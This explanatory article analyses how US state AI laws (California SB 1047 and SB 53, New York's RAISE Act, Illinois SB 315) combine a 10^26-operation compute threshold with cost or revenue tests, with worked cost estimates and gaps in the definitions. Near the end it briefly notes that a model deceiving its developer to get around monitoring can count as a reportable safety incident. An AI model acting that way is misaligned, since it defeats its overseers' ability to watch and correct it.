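# Compute thresholds combined with cost or revenue tests in US state AI laws

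## The three bills and the logic of a two-part test

Some US states use a two-part test to decide which artificial intelligence developers to regulate. One part is the amount of computation used to train a model, and the other is either the cost of that computation or the developer's revenue in the previous year. California's legislature combined the two in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The financial test in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed since the legislature passed it. Illinois adopted the California version in SB 315 in July 2026.

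The financial condition is harder to explain than the compute threshold. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so compute is at least roughly linked to the harm a model might do. Revenue has no such direct link, because a model can do the same things whether or not anyone pays for it, though a company with many customers may put its model into more hands. Either the financial condition is a proxy for something that matters to safety, or legislators included it for another reason.

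### Training compute and the 10^26 line

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output, such as an answer. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs and adjust the weights slightly. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of those operations. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The statutory phrase is "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part.

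SB 1047's separate definition of a "computing cluster" helps show how large 10^26 operations is. The bill's text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, it would need about a month.

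The SB 1047 threshold of 10^26 operations is a total rather than a rate, so a slow cluster can also reach it, given more time. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would describe a machine a million times faster than the computing cluster defined in the bill.

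Legislators want to reach models that could help cause mass casualties, but nobody can test a model for that before it exists. They count operations instead because a developer knows beforehand roughly how much computing it plans to buy. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to an official list of what makes a good trigger. A count of operations does well on the first two but less well on the third, since the developer holds the records.

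A legislature could also regulate AI by what people use it for. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, contrasted SB 1047 with a Colorado bill that sorts AI systems by business sector or application. A use-based rule doesn't cover a general-purpose model until somebody applies it to a regulated task, so it is poorly suited to concerns about what the model can do regardless of who uses it.

Foley & Lardner traced California's figure of 10^26 to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The states kept the figure even though that order is no longer in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and a 2026 order has since created a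 separate federal category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight.

No known model exceeded the compute threshold when California first borrowed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its June analysis of SB 1047, described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The threshold was a guess about where danger might begin, made before anyone could check it against a model that exceeded it.

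### From SB 1047 to the Illinois copy

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, and the full legislature had approved it by mid-September. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, after what MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention". Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill became law on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

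New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repealed the original article and replaced it with text taken largely from SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

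Illinois started from the same template. Its legislature sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the National Law Review reported that he signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its heaviest duties do not apply until 2028.

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed regulated conduct. A covered developer had to adopt a safety protocol and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. SB 1047 also required a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 mainly require disclosure. Developers must publish facts about their models and report serious incidents, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. In Illinois, an outside auditor checks compliance.

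That change makes the trigger matter less. A developer outside SB 1047's scope would have avoided a ban on dangerous releases, while one outside the upper tier of SB 53 avoids paperwork, some of it demanding. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths. The original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, while the amended act allows $1 million and $3 million.

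### Five triggers side by side

The table gives the condition that a developer or its model must meet for the full set of duties to apply. In it, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on additional data, and "distillation" means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it gains similar abilities at lower cost.

| Law | Compute condition | Financial condition | Other route into coverage |
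|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations | That computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost over $10 million |
| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Developer and its affiliates had gross revenues over $500 million in the preceding calendar year | None |
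| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The model's compute cost exceeded $100 million, and the developer has spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | Distilling such a model at a compute cost over $5 million; the condition on total spending still applies |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53: over $500 million, affiliates included, preceding calendar year | None |
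| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53: over $500 million, affiliates included, preceding calendar year | None |

The table shows the SB 1047 rule that would have applied before 2027. From that year, a state agency could have reset the two compute figures, while the dollar figures could have changed only with inflation. The entry for the original New York text follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the later amendment cites as the text it amends. Some summaries differ, including Cooley's, which describes the original test as more than 5 million dollars on a single frontier model and more than 100 million in total. That wording comes from an earlier Senate print of the bill, and legislators dropped the single-model condition before passage.

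In SB 1047, the compute and cost conditions both apply to the model, so one company could have a covered model and an uncovered one. In SB 53 and its copies, the compute condition applies to the model, but the revenue condition applies to the company together with its affiliates (the firms that control it, or that it or its owners control). Developers below the revenue threshold are still covered by these laws, which impose a lighter set of duties on anyone who trains a frontier model.

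The word "foundation" adds a third condition. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed applied to any AI model that met their thresholds. The New York State Senate (2026) text, like California's and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies only to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built for one narrow scientific purpose could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside all three current laws.

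### What "and" removes and "or" adds

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the two-part test. A search company has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $200 billion. A startup has raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but had only $30 million in revenue last year. A bank with revenue of $50 billion has trained a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold.

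A rule based on compute alone covers the search company and the startup. A rule that also requires revenues over 500 million dollars excludes the startup. A rule that requires only one of the two, compute or revenue, covers all three companies, including the bank.

The pattern is general. Whoever satisfies two conditions has already satisfied the first, so a second condition joined by "and" can remove developers from the covered group and can never add one. A condition joined by "or" can add and never remove. If C is the set of developers over the compute line and F the set over the financial line, then

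C ∩ F ⊆ C ⊆ C ∪ F.

Changing the dollar figure does not alter this. Lowering the revenue threshold to 20 million dollars would cover the startup again, and lowering it to zero would leave the financial condition with no effect on anyone with sales, but no figure would cover the bank. If every developer over 10^26 operations also has revenues over 500 million dollars, the revenue condition excludes nobody, and compute is the binding condition, meaning that it decides who is covered.

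Different versions of SB 1047 used "or" and "and" to combine a compute threshold with a second test. An early version, as described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, covered models that reached the 10^26 threshold or met a test based on what could reasonably be expected of them, so a model could qualify without reaching the threshold. In June 2024, the bill's test for fine-tuned models used compute alone. The final text added "and over 10 million dollars", which could reduce the number of fine-tuned models covered but not increase it.

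The effect of New York's amendment is harder to determine because lawmakers changed several conditions at once. They removed the $100 million cost condition from the definition of a frontier model, which can only add models, and the distillation route, which can only exclude them. For large developers, they replaced a spending condition with a revenue condition, which could add or remove developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, writes that the amendment narrows the class of large developers, which may be true of today's developers but does not follow from the text. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a single model past 10^26 operations for $60 million would have escaped the original test but meets the new one. A startup that spent $300 million on such a model and sold little would have met the original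 test but does not meet the new one.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and three explanations

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers someone its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out someone its purpose does reach. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is over-inclusive on an empty road and under-inclusive in fog. An "and" condition reduces over-inclusion but risks under-inclusion. Exempting the startup's model improves the rule if the model is harmless, but it is a mistake if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, even though investors rather than customers paid for it.

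Which of these it is depends on the law's purpose, and SB 53 has two aims. One is to guard against catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The other, stated in the legislature's findings, is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold is already meant to exclude companies behind the frontier, so the revenue condition can exempt only developers that have crossed that threshold from the heavier duties. As long as 10^26 operations marks the frontier, these are small companies at the frontier, which the finding does not mention. Once the frontier has moved well past 10^26, some of them will be behind it. The legislature also acknowledges in its findings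 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The financial tests may be meant to track risk, with money as a second, rougher measure of how capable a model is or how widely it will spread. If so, the developers they exempt should have noticeably less dangerous models than those they cover. SB 53 offers only limited support for this explanation. Its review clause describes the intended upper tier as "well-resourced" developers, which refers to their means rather than to risk, and a well-resourced company can have almost no revenue.

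Another explanation is that the tests protect small firms from costs they cannot easily bear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047 partly on this ground, insisting that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups" and that only later legislation could remove the $100 million floor. This explanation holds only if the exempted firms are small in ways that make compliance harder, and if the duties they avoid are heavy enough for the exemption to matter.

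The figures may also be the result of a bargain. In its later analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". This is direct evidence of negotiation, but it does not rule out the other explanations, since opponents may have had a good argument about small firms or risk. Because the figure was negotiated, the legislature's choice of $500 million over $100 million is not enough by itself to justify the higher threshold.

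## How the training-cost tests work

California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as passed covered a model trained from scratch only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Both priced the computing at cloud rental rates instead of using the developer's recorded costs. At 2024 rental rates, California's dollar condition would have excluded few models, if any, because 10^26 operations cost well over $100 million on most assumptions. New York's legislature added a condition on a developer's total spending, which on the most natural reading could exclude only developers that had never trained a model above both thresholds from scratch.

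### The wording of SB 1047's cost condition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the governor, defines a covered model by computing power over 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". "Of which" refers to the computing power, so salaries, offices and payments for data do not count towards the $100 million. All of the computing counts, including the first 10^26 operations.

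The bill prices that computing at the average market prices of cloud compute, which is computing capacity rented from data centre owners. A developer that owns its machines pays no rent, and one with a large contract may pay well below the market rate, but both would have used the market average.

The relevant prices are those at the start of training. A large run can last for months and rental prices can change in that time, so a fixed date lets a developer determine once whether its model is covered. SB 1047 required cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol before a developer began to train a covered model, so the developer needed to know beforehand whether the law applied. It could work this out from the planned number of operations and a known price, but this method works less well if the run grows. A developer that planned 9 × 10^25 operations and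 then continued past 10^26 would have discovered near the end that it had owed duties from the first day, and the definition has no rule for that case.

The bill leaves the calculation to the developer, who must assess the cost "reasonably", so a court could have rejected an absurd figure. But the definition does not require the developer to file its calculation with anyone, and a developer that arrived at $95 million would have had little reason to publish it. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer using enough computing to train a covered model intended to train one. This would have been a partial check, but not on developers that used their own data centres.

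From January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. With steady inflation of 3 percent, it would have reached about $116 million after five adjustments. That index tracks what households pay for things like housing and food, so the adjustment had no connection to the AI chip rents that go into training cost. Those rents were falling steeply while consumer prices rose.

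### What 10^26 operations cost in 2024

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. To estimate what a training run would cost at market rates, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, multiplied the price of a chip-hour by the number of chip-hours in the run. A developer that knows only how many operations it plans can work out the chip-hours from the speed of the chip:

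cost = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate a chip achieves over a real run, where chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

NVIDIA's H100 was a standard chip for large training runs in 2024. NVIDIA lists its peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips calculations involving zeros that occur in a regular pattern and doubles the rate (NVIDIA 2022). Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion.

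Assume a utilisation of 40 percent, which is a plausible round figure and not a measurement. One H100 then performs this many operations in an hour:

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18

Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running day and night for a little over three months. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $175 million.

The price of $2.50 falls within a wide range of reports from the time, and the market price seems uncertain even in retrospect. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, wrote that H100s rented for $8 an hour in 2023, for those who could get them, and counted seven resale markets offering them for under $2 in October 2024. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a post on a vendor's blog, reported that Silicon Data's rental index stood at $3.06 in September 2024. Crosley also dates the $8 peak to late 2024, which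 is hard to reconcile with that index and with Cheah's account.

The cost condition starts to matter only when the price is low enough for 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million. On the same assumptions, that happens at

$100 million ÷ 70.2 million chip-hours ≈ $1.42 per chip-hour.

When a chip-hour costs more than $1.42, every model over the compute threshold also costs over $100 million, so the compute threshold determines which models the bill covers. At $2.50, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the compute threshold. At $1, it buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could exceed the compute threshold by 40 percent before the bill covered its model. In effect, the threshold is 10^26 operations or the number that $100 million buys, whichever is greater.

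The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection correctly told critics that the bill covered only models that used over $100 million of computing. But in 2024, a bill without a dollar figure would have covered nearly the same models. The figure's main benefits to startups were that they could understand it without knowing what a floating-point operation is and that it protected them against a future fall in computing prices.

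### How the developer's choices move the figure

Each input in the formula involves some choice. The table shows how the cost of a run of exactly 10^26 operations on H100s changes when one input at a time differs from the base case. Costs are rounded to the nearest $5 million.

| Change from the base case | Chip-hours (millions) | Price per chip-hour | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: BF16, 40 percent utilisation | 70 | $2.50 | $175 |
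| Utilisation of 30 percent | 94 | $2.50 | $235 |
| Utilisation of 50 percent | 56 | $2.50 | $140 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 35 | $2.50 | $90 |
| Auction price for a few chips | 70 | $1.00 | $70 |
| Resale price | 70 | $2.00 | $140 |
| Silicon Data index, September 2024 | 70 | $3.06 | $215 |
| Large provider, three-year contract | 70 | $4.00 | $280 |
| Large provider, on demand | 70 | $10.00 | $700 |

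The row for 8-bit numbers shows a run that meets the bill's compute condition but costs too little for the bill to cover the model. An H100 works twice as fast in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, as in BF16. Under SB 1047, an operation counts as one operation whatever its precision, so a run of 10^26 operations meets the compute condition in either format. But the FP8 run needs half the chip-hours, and at $2.50 per chip-hour it costs about $90 million.

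NVIDIA claims that its software maintains accuracy while switching between FP8 and 16-bit calculations during a run. If so, two developers could have trained equally capable models with the same number of operations, and the bill would have covered only the one that used the older 16-bit format. The cost gap would be smaller in practice because part of an FP8 run stays in 16 bits. Utilisation may also fall when the chip's peak rate doubles, and an FP8 run with utilisation under 35 percent would cost more than $100 million.

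Utilisation has a similar effect. A developer that keeps its chips busy finishes training in fewer hours, and so reports a lower cost than one that loses a third of its time to faults and idle machines. This difference has nothing to do with how dangerous the finished model is. A cost condition therefore makes it easier for the most efficient developers to stay under the threshold, and they often have the strongest models.

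The choice of price makes the largest difference. "Average" could mean an average over providers or over all the chip-hours they sell, and the bill does not specify a contract length. The $1 price in the table comes from auctions in August 2024 where, Cheah wrote, small blocks of H100 time lasting days to weeks sold for $1 to $2 an hour. The highest prices come from a reader's comment on Cheah's Latent.Space article. The comment put H100s at Amazon, Microsoft and Google above $4 an hour on three-year commitments and above $10 on demand. A comment is weak evidence, but those companies are a large part of the cloud market, and any average that included their list prices would be well above $2.

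A developer that wanted to stay outside the bill could have argued for the auction price. A court would probably have found that price unreasonable for a run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips for months, since nobody sells that kind of capacity at auction. Prices between $2 and $4 leave more room for honest disagreement. Several indexes are also now available, including the index of one-year H100 rentals that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced when supply later tightened.

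Some chips have no ordinary market price. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which it does not sell and only partly rents out, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their value in two ways. For the fourth generation, they put the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 per chip and the price of an equivalent chip from another maker at about $12,100. These are purchase values, not rents, but a developer with chips that nobody rents would have faced the same problem under SB 1047, which has no instructions for valuing such chips.

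Small differences in precision, utilisation and price can combine to produce a large difference in reported cost. A developer that trained in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation and found an average price of $2 would have reported about $55 million for 10^26 operations. One that trained in BF16 at 30 percent and found an average price of $4 would have reported about $375 million. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable, but the second is nearly seven times the first.

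### What a cloud price leaves out

Rental prices are a poor guide to what a company with its own data centres spends on training. Cottier and colleagues compared them with the cost to an owner, which they calculated as the hardware's loss in value during the training run plus energy. In their model, hardware is worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after a year. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, and they recommended the owner's cost as the better measure for frontier models.

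By that ratio, a run valued at $100 million under SB 1047 would have cost an owner about $50 million. The gap had probably narrowed by late 2024, because the study used prices up to 2023 and rental prices fell sharply afterwards.

A model's training cost depends heavily on what is counted, and OpenAI's GPT-4 is an extreme example. According to the same study, the hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy. Including all the experiments and other runs during GPT-4's development raises the hardware cost alone to about $90 million. A law that referred only to "the cost of the model" would have invited litigation over which of these figures it meant, and SB 1047's more specific wording avoids most of that.

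The bill refers to the computing power used to train the model, which most naturally excludes abandoned runs and experiments on other models, though the text does not say so outright. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's whole development uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing power as the final run. For the $175 million run above, the total computing cost would be $210 million to $700 million.

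Staff costs are also left out. For the four models that the team studied closely, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost, including their shares in the company. Those totals still exclude the cost of buying training data and the cost of data-centre buildings, for which the team had no estimates.

The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used a broader measure of cost to cap fines. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. A developer would have needed the market value of the training computation to determine whether the bill applied, and the development cost to calculate the maximum fine.

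The narrower figure, which counts only computing, is a good trigger because a developer can calculate it before training, and an outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can roughly check it. Salaries are harder to assign to one model because the same engineers work on several at once. But by the time a company reaches a threshold of $100 million in computing, it may have spent several times that amount in total.

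### Fine-tuned models under SB 1047

Under SB 1047's separate thresholds for fine-tuning, anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. This mattered most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the drafters had to decide when responsibility for such a model passes from the company that made it to the company that changed it.

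On the base-case assumptions, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours and cost about $53 million, more than five times the $10 million in the cost condition for fine-tuned models. That condition could exclude a fine-tuned model only if a chip-hour cost less than about 47 cents, a third of the price at which the main cost condition begins to matter. Adding the condition after June 2024 therefore had no effect at the prices of the time.

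The cost test made the bill easier to defend. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* assures readers that a person who fine-tunes a model using less than $10 million of computing is not a developer and has no obligations. That is true, but in 2024 a person could have spent five times as much and still not have been a developer.

The amendment also seems to have left a gap in another definition. SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well as for the model itself. In the June version, these included any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so every fine-tuned copy was either a derivative or a new covered model. The final text required a cost of more than $10 million for these derivatives too. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million and otherwise unchanged is neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

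Under the base-case assumptions, the definition would have covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $53 million. It would unfortunately have left out copies with cheaper fine-tuning, which can strip a model of its safeguards. The practical effect is uncertain, because the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, and a court might have read the definition in light of its purpose.

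The inflation clause contains a smaller error. It adjusts the dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model but not those in the definition of a derivative, so the two $10 million figures would have diverged from 2026.

### New York's original definitions

The RAISE Act as passed used the same basic method with tighter wording. It defined "compute cost" as the cost of the computing in the final training run, at the average published US market prices of cloud compute when training began. The words "final training run" exclude failed runs and experiments, which SB 1047 did not do explicitly. The word "published" excludes confidential contracts, which raises the average because large customers negotiate discounts. At $4 to $10 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $280 million to $700 million, so New York's cost condition was even less likely than California's to exclude a model over the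 compute threshold.

A model counted as a frontier model if it was trained past both the 10^26 operations and $100 million thresholds, or if it was distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of over $100 million on compute for frontier models.

The aggregate-spend test does not cover a company that trains many medium-sized models, because it counts only spending on frontier models. Suppose that prices fall and a company trains five models from scratch, each with slightly more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost of $60 million. The company has spent $300 million, but its total under the act is zero because none of the models cost over $100 million, so none is a frontier model.

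The aggregate-spend test is redundant for a company that has trained one model over both thresholds, because that model alone brings the company's total above $100 million. The act measures spending in "compute costs", which it defines by market prices. A company that used its own hardware and paid $55 million for a model valued at $110 million would therefore have a weak argument that it had not "spent" $100 million. The test could exclude only developers whose frontier models are all distilled.

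The earlier New York State Senate print applied the $5 million figure to large developers and set no minimum cost for distilled models, which led to some mistaken summaries. A reader of the LessWrong post *RTFB the RAISE Act* asked where to find the $5 million clause for distilled models, because it seemed to be missing from the text linked from the Senate's website. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) both follow the text that passed, which applies the $5 million figure to distilled models.

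Moving the figure changed the safety duties of large companies. A company that had spent $300 million training a model and then $1 million distilling a small one from it would have owed safety duties for both under the earlier print, but only for the first under the version that passed.

### A distilled model and its developer

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of about $700 million on the base-case assumptions. It then uses that model's outputs to train a smaller one for everyday use. The smaller model takes 8 million chip-hours, costs $20 million and uses about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a ninth of the compute threshold. A law based on compute alone would not cover it, even though it may be nearly as capable as the original. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the smaller model would have been a frontier model because it cost more than $5 million.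 The laboratory would already have been a large developer, so it would have needed a safety protocol for the smaller model before releasing it.

Suppose a startup distils its own model from the laboratory's large one for $8 million. This is also a frontier model, but the startup has no duties under the act because its total is $8 million and the act requires more than $100 million. It would become a large developer only with its thirteenth such model, when its total reached $104 million. If each model cost just over the $5 million minimum, it would take about twenty.

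This weakens one of the main objections to the bill. The *RAISE Act campaign* by the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, warned that the act applied to distilled models and would have a chilling effect on startups and researchers. The warning is mostly wrong about who would owe duties, since very few startups could spend over $100 million on distillation. The group also argued that New York's developers would lose the chance to build on the latest models. That could happen if large companies responded to the act by releasing fewer models, and no threshold that exempts startups would prevent it.

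The distillation rule also had gaps. The act defined distillation as a supervised learning technique, meaning training on examples with known answers, that produces a smaller model with capabilities similar or equivalent to the original's. This definition excluded a model the same size as the original. It also excluded a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which uses scores instead of worked answers, even if the original model supplied the scores. The original also had to exceed the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds, so a model distilled from another distilled model did not count.

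Measuring the $5 million could be difficult too. To distil a model, a developer must run the larger one many times to produce training examples, which can use a lot of computing. The act counted only computing "used in the final training run", which arguably included running the larger model alongside the smaller one during training, but not generating the examples beforehand. A startup that distilled somebody else's model might also have no way of knowing whether the original had cost more than $100 million, because that depended on an assessment by the company that trained it.

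### Universities, transfers and accumulated spending

New York's act exempted accredited colleges and universities from being large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university that sold access to a frontier model could therefore have lost the exemption for that part of its work. An independent research institute did not qualify, even if it had the same aims and the same model. SB 1047's definitions contained no exemption for universities. Both bills excluded government bodies by defining a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. Few universities would have needed an exemption, because the threshold was over $100 million in computing costs.

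The act also made a buyer the large developer if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none. A small company that bought the rights to an abandoned model for $1 million would have taken on the full set of duties without having spent anything on training. This rule assigns duties based on the model, regardless of the company's size, as one would expect of a law concerned with risk. It is the only part of the act's definitions that does so without requiring the company to have spent a minimum amount.

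A large developer could lose that status only through such a sale. The act added up the compute costs of a developer's frontier models with no time limit, so old spending continued to count and new models could only add to the total. It fixed each model's compute cost at the prices when training began, so later falls in chip prices did not reduce the total.

A company that only distils models and spends $45 million, $40 million and $30 million on them in three successive years would pass $100 million in the third year, with a total of $115 million. That total would never fall, even if the company then stopped training altogether. Inflation would also make the threshold easier to reach, because New York's figures had no adjustment of the kind in SB 1047. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, $100 million would be worth about $74 million in the original money.

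Permanent status would have placed little burden on a company that had left the business, because the main duties applied to developers that were deploying a frontier model. One rationale for permanent status is that a model remains as capable as it was at release, even if its developer's finances later worsen.

Under the revenue test that replaced New York's version, by contrast, a frontier developer can stop being a large frontier developer when its revenue falls, even if the same models are still in use. A developer with revenue of $600 million in one year and $450 million in the next would be a large frontier developer in the year after the first figure but not in the year after the second. It would still owe the lighter duties, whereas a developer that did not meet the financial condition in New York's original act owed nothing under that act.

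## How the revenue test works

Under SB 53, a developer's duties depend on its revenue in the previous year rather than the cost of its training run. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model over the compute threshold (a frontier model) is a frontier developer, and one that also meets the $500 million revenue condition is a large frontier developer. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers. Most companies can find their revenue in their accounts, whereas the training-cost tests depended on an average market price that nobody had settled. But the legislature did not define "gross revenues" or "control". Also, because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can earn billions of dollars before it becomes a large frontier developer.

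### What counts as revenue

"Gross" revenue is revenue before subtracting costs, so profit is irrelevant. A frontier developer with sales of $600 million and costs of $5 billion still counts as large. Money from investors and lenders is not revenue in ordinary accounting, so a developer with a large training budget but few or no sales stays in the lower tier however much it raises.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains no accounting rules, so it leaves open some ordinary questions, such as when a payment counts as revenue. For example, a customer might pay a developer $600 million in December 2026 for a service that it will use throughout 2027. If revenue means cash received, the developer is large in 2027. Under the usual accounting rules, the developer earns the money as it provides the service, so it becomes large only in 2028.

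Revenue is also hard to determine when a developer sells through a cloud company. If customers pay the cloud company $600 million to use the developer's model and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the developer's revenue could be $600 million or $480 million. The word "gross" suggests the higher figure, but it doesn't establish which company made the sale. Interest is less likely to count, since companies normally report it separately from revenue. But $15 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $600 million a year, so counting interest could determine whether a developer with no customers meets the test. A court would probably start from the developer's audited accounts.

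The test uses actual revenue for the calendar year, not the annualised figure that AI companies often announce. A developer that sold $50 million of services in December can claim annualised revenue of $600 million, even if it sold only $250 million over the year. A company whose financial year doesn't end in December has to calculate its calendar-year revenue separately.

The revenue does not have to come from AI or from California. A supermarket chain with $600 million in sales, all in other states, would count as large if it trained a frontier model. Counting only AI revenue would have required rules for dividing the income of companies that build their models into other products. Total revenue is simpler, and it is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to how many people use its models. Unlike SB 1047's dollar figures, the $500 million threshold does not rise with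 inflation.

### Affiliates and control

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, even when control runs through a chain of companies. Otherwise, a company with revenue of $200 billion could avoid the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

The rule applies beyond ordinary corporate groups. Suppose one investor controls both an AI startup with $10 million in revenue and a shipping firm with $700 million. The startup is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, even if the two businesses are otherwise unrelated. The investor could presumably be an individual; the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" explicitly include individuals.

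The act sets no percentage at which control begins. A majority of the votes would surely be enough. With a smaller share, control may depend on board seats, vetoes and contracts. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405 defines an affiliate in almost the same words, and it defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or some other means. A California court might well borrow that definition, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

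It is also unclear how to count sales between companies in the same group. Suppose a laboratory sells $300 million of AI services to a sister company, which resells them to the public for $350 million. Their separate revenues add up to $650 million, which is over the threshold. Group accounts, which cancel out internal sales, would show $350 million.

### What each tier owes

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer that already publishes a model card, the usual document describing a new model, can put this information there.

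It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to injury, death or one of the catastrophic harms in the act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this narrowing among the changes to the bill in its September 2025 analysis. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

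The act prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also prohibits them from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the act.

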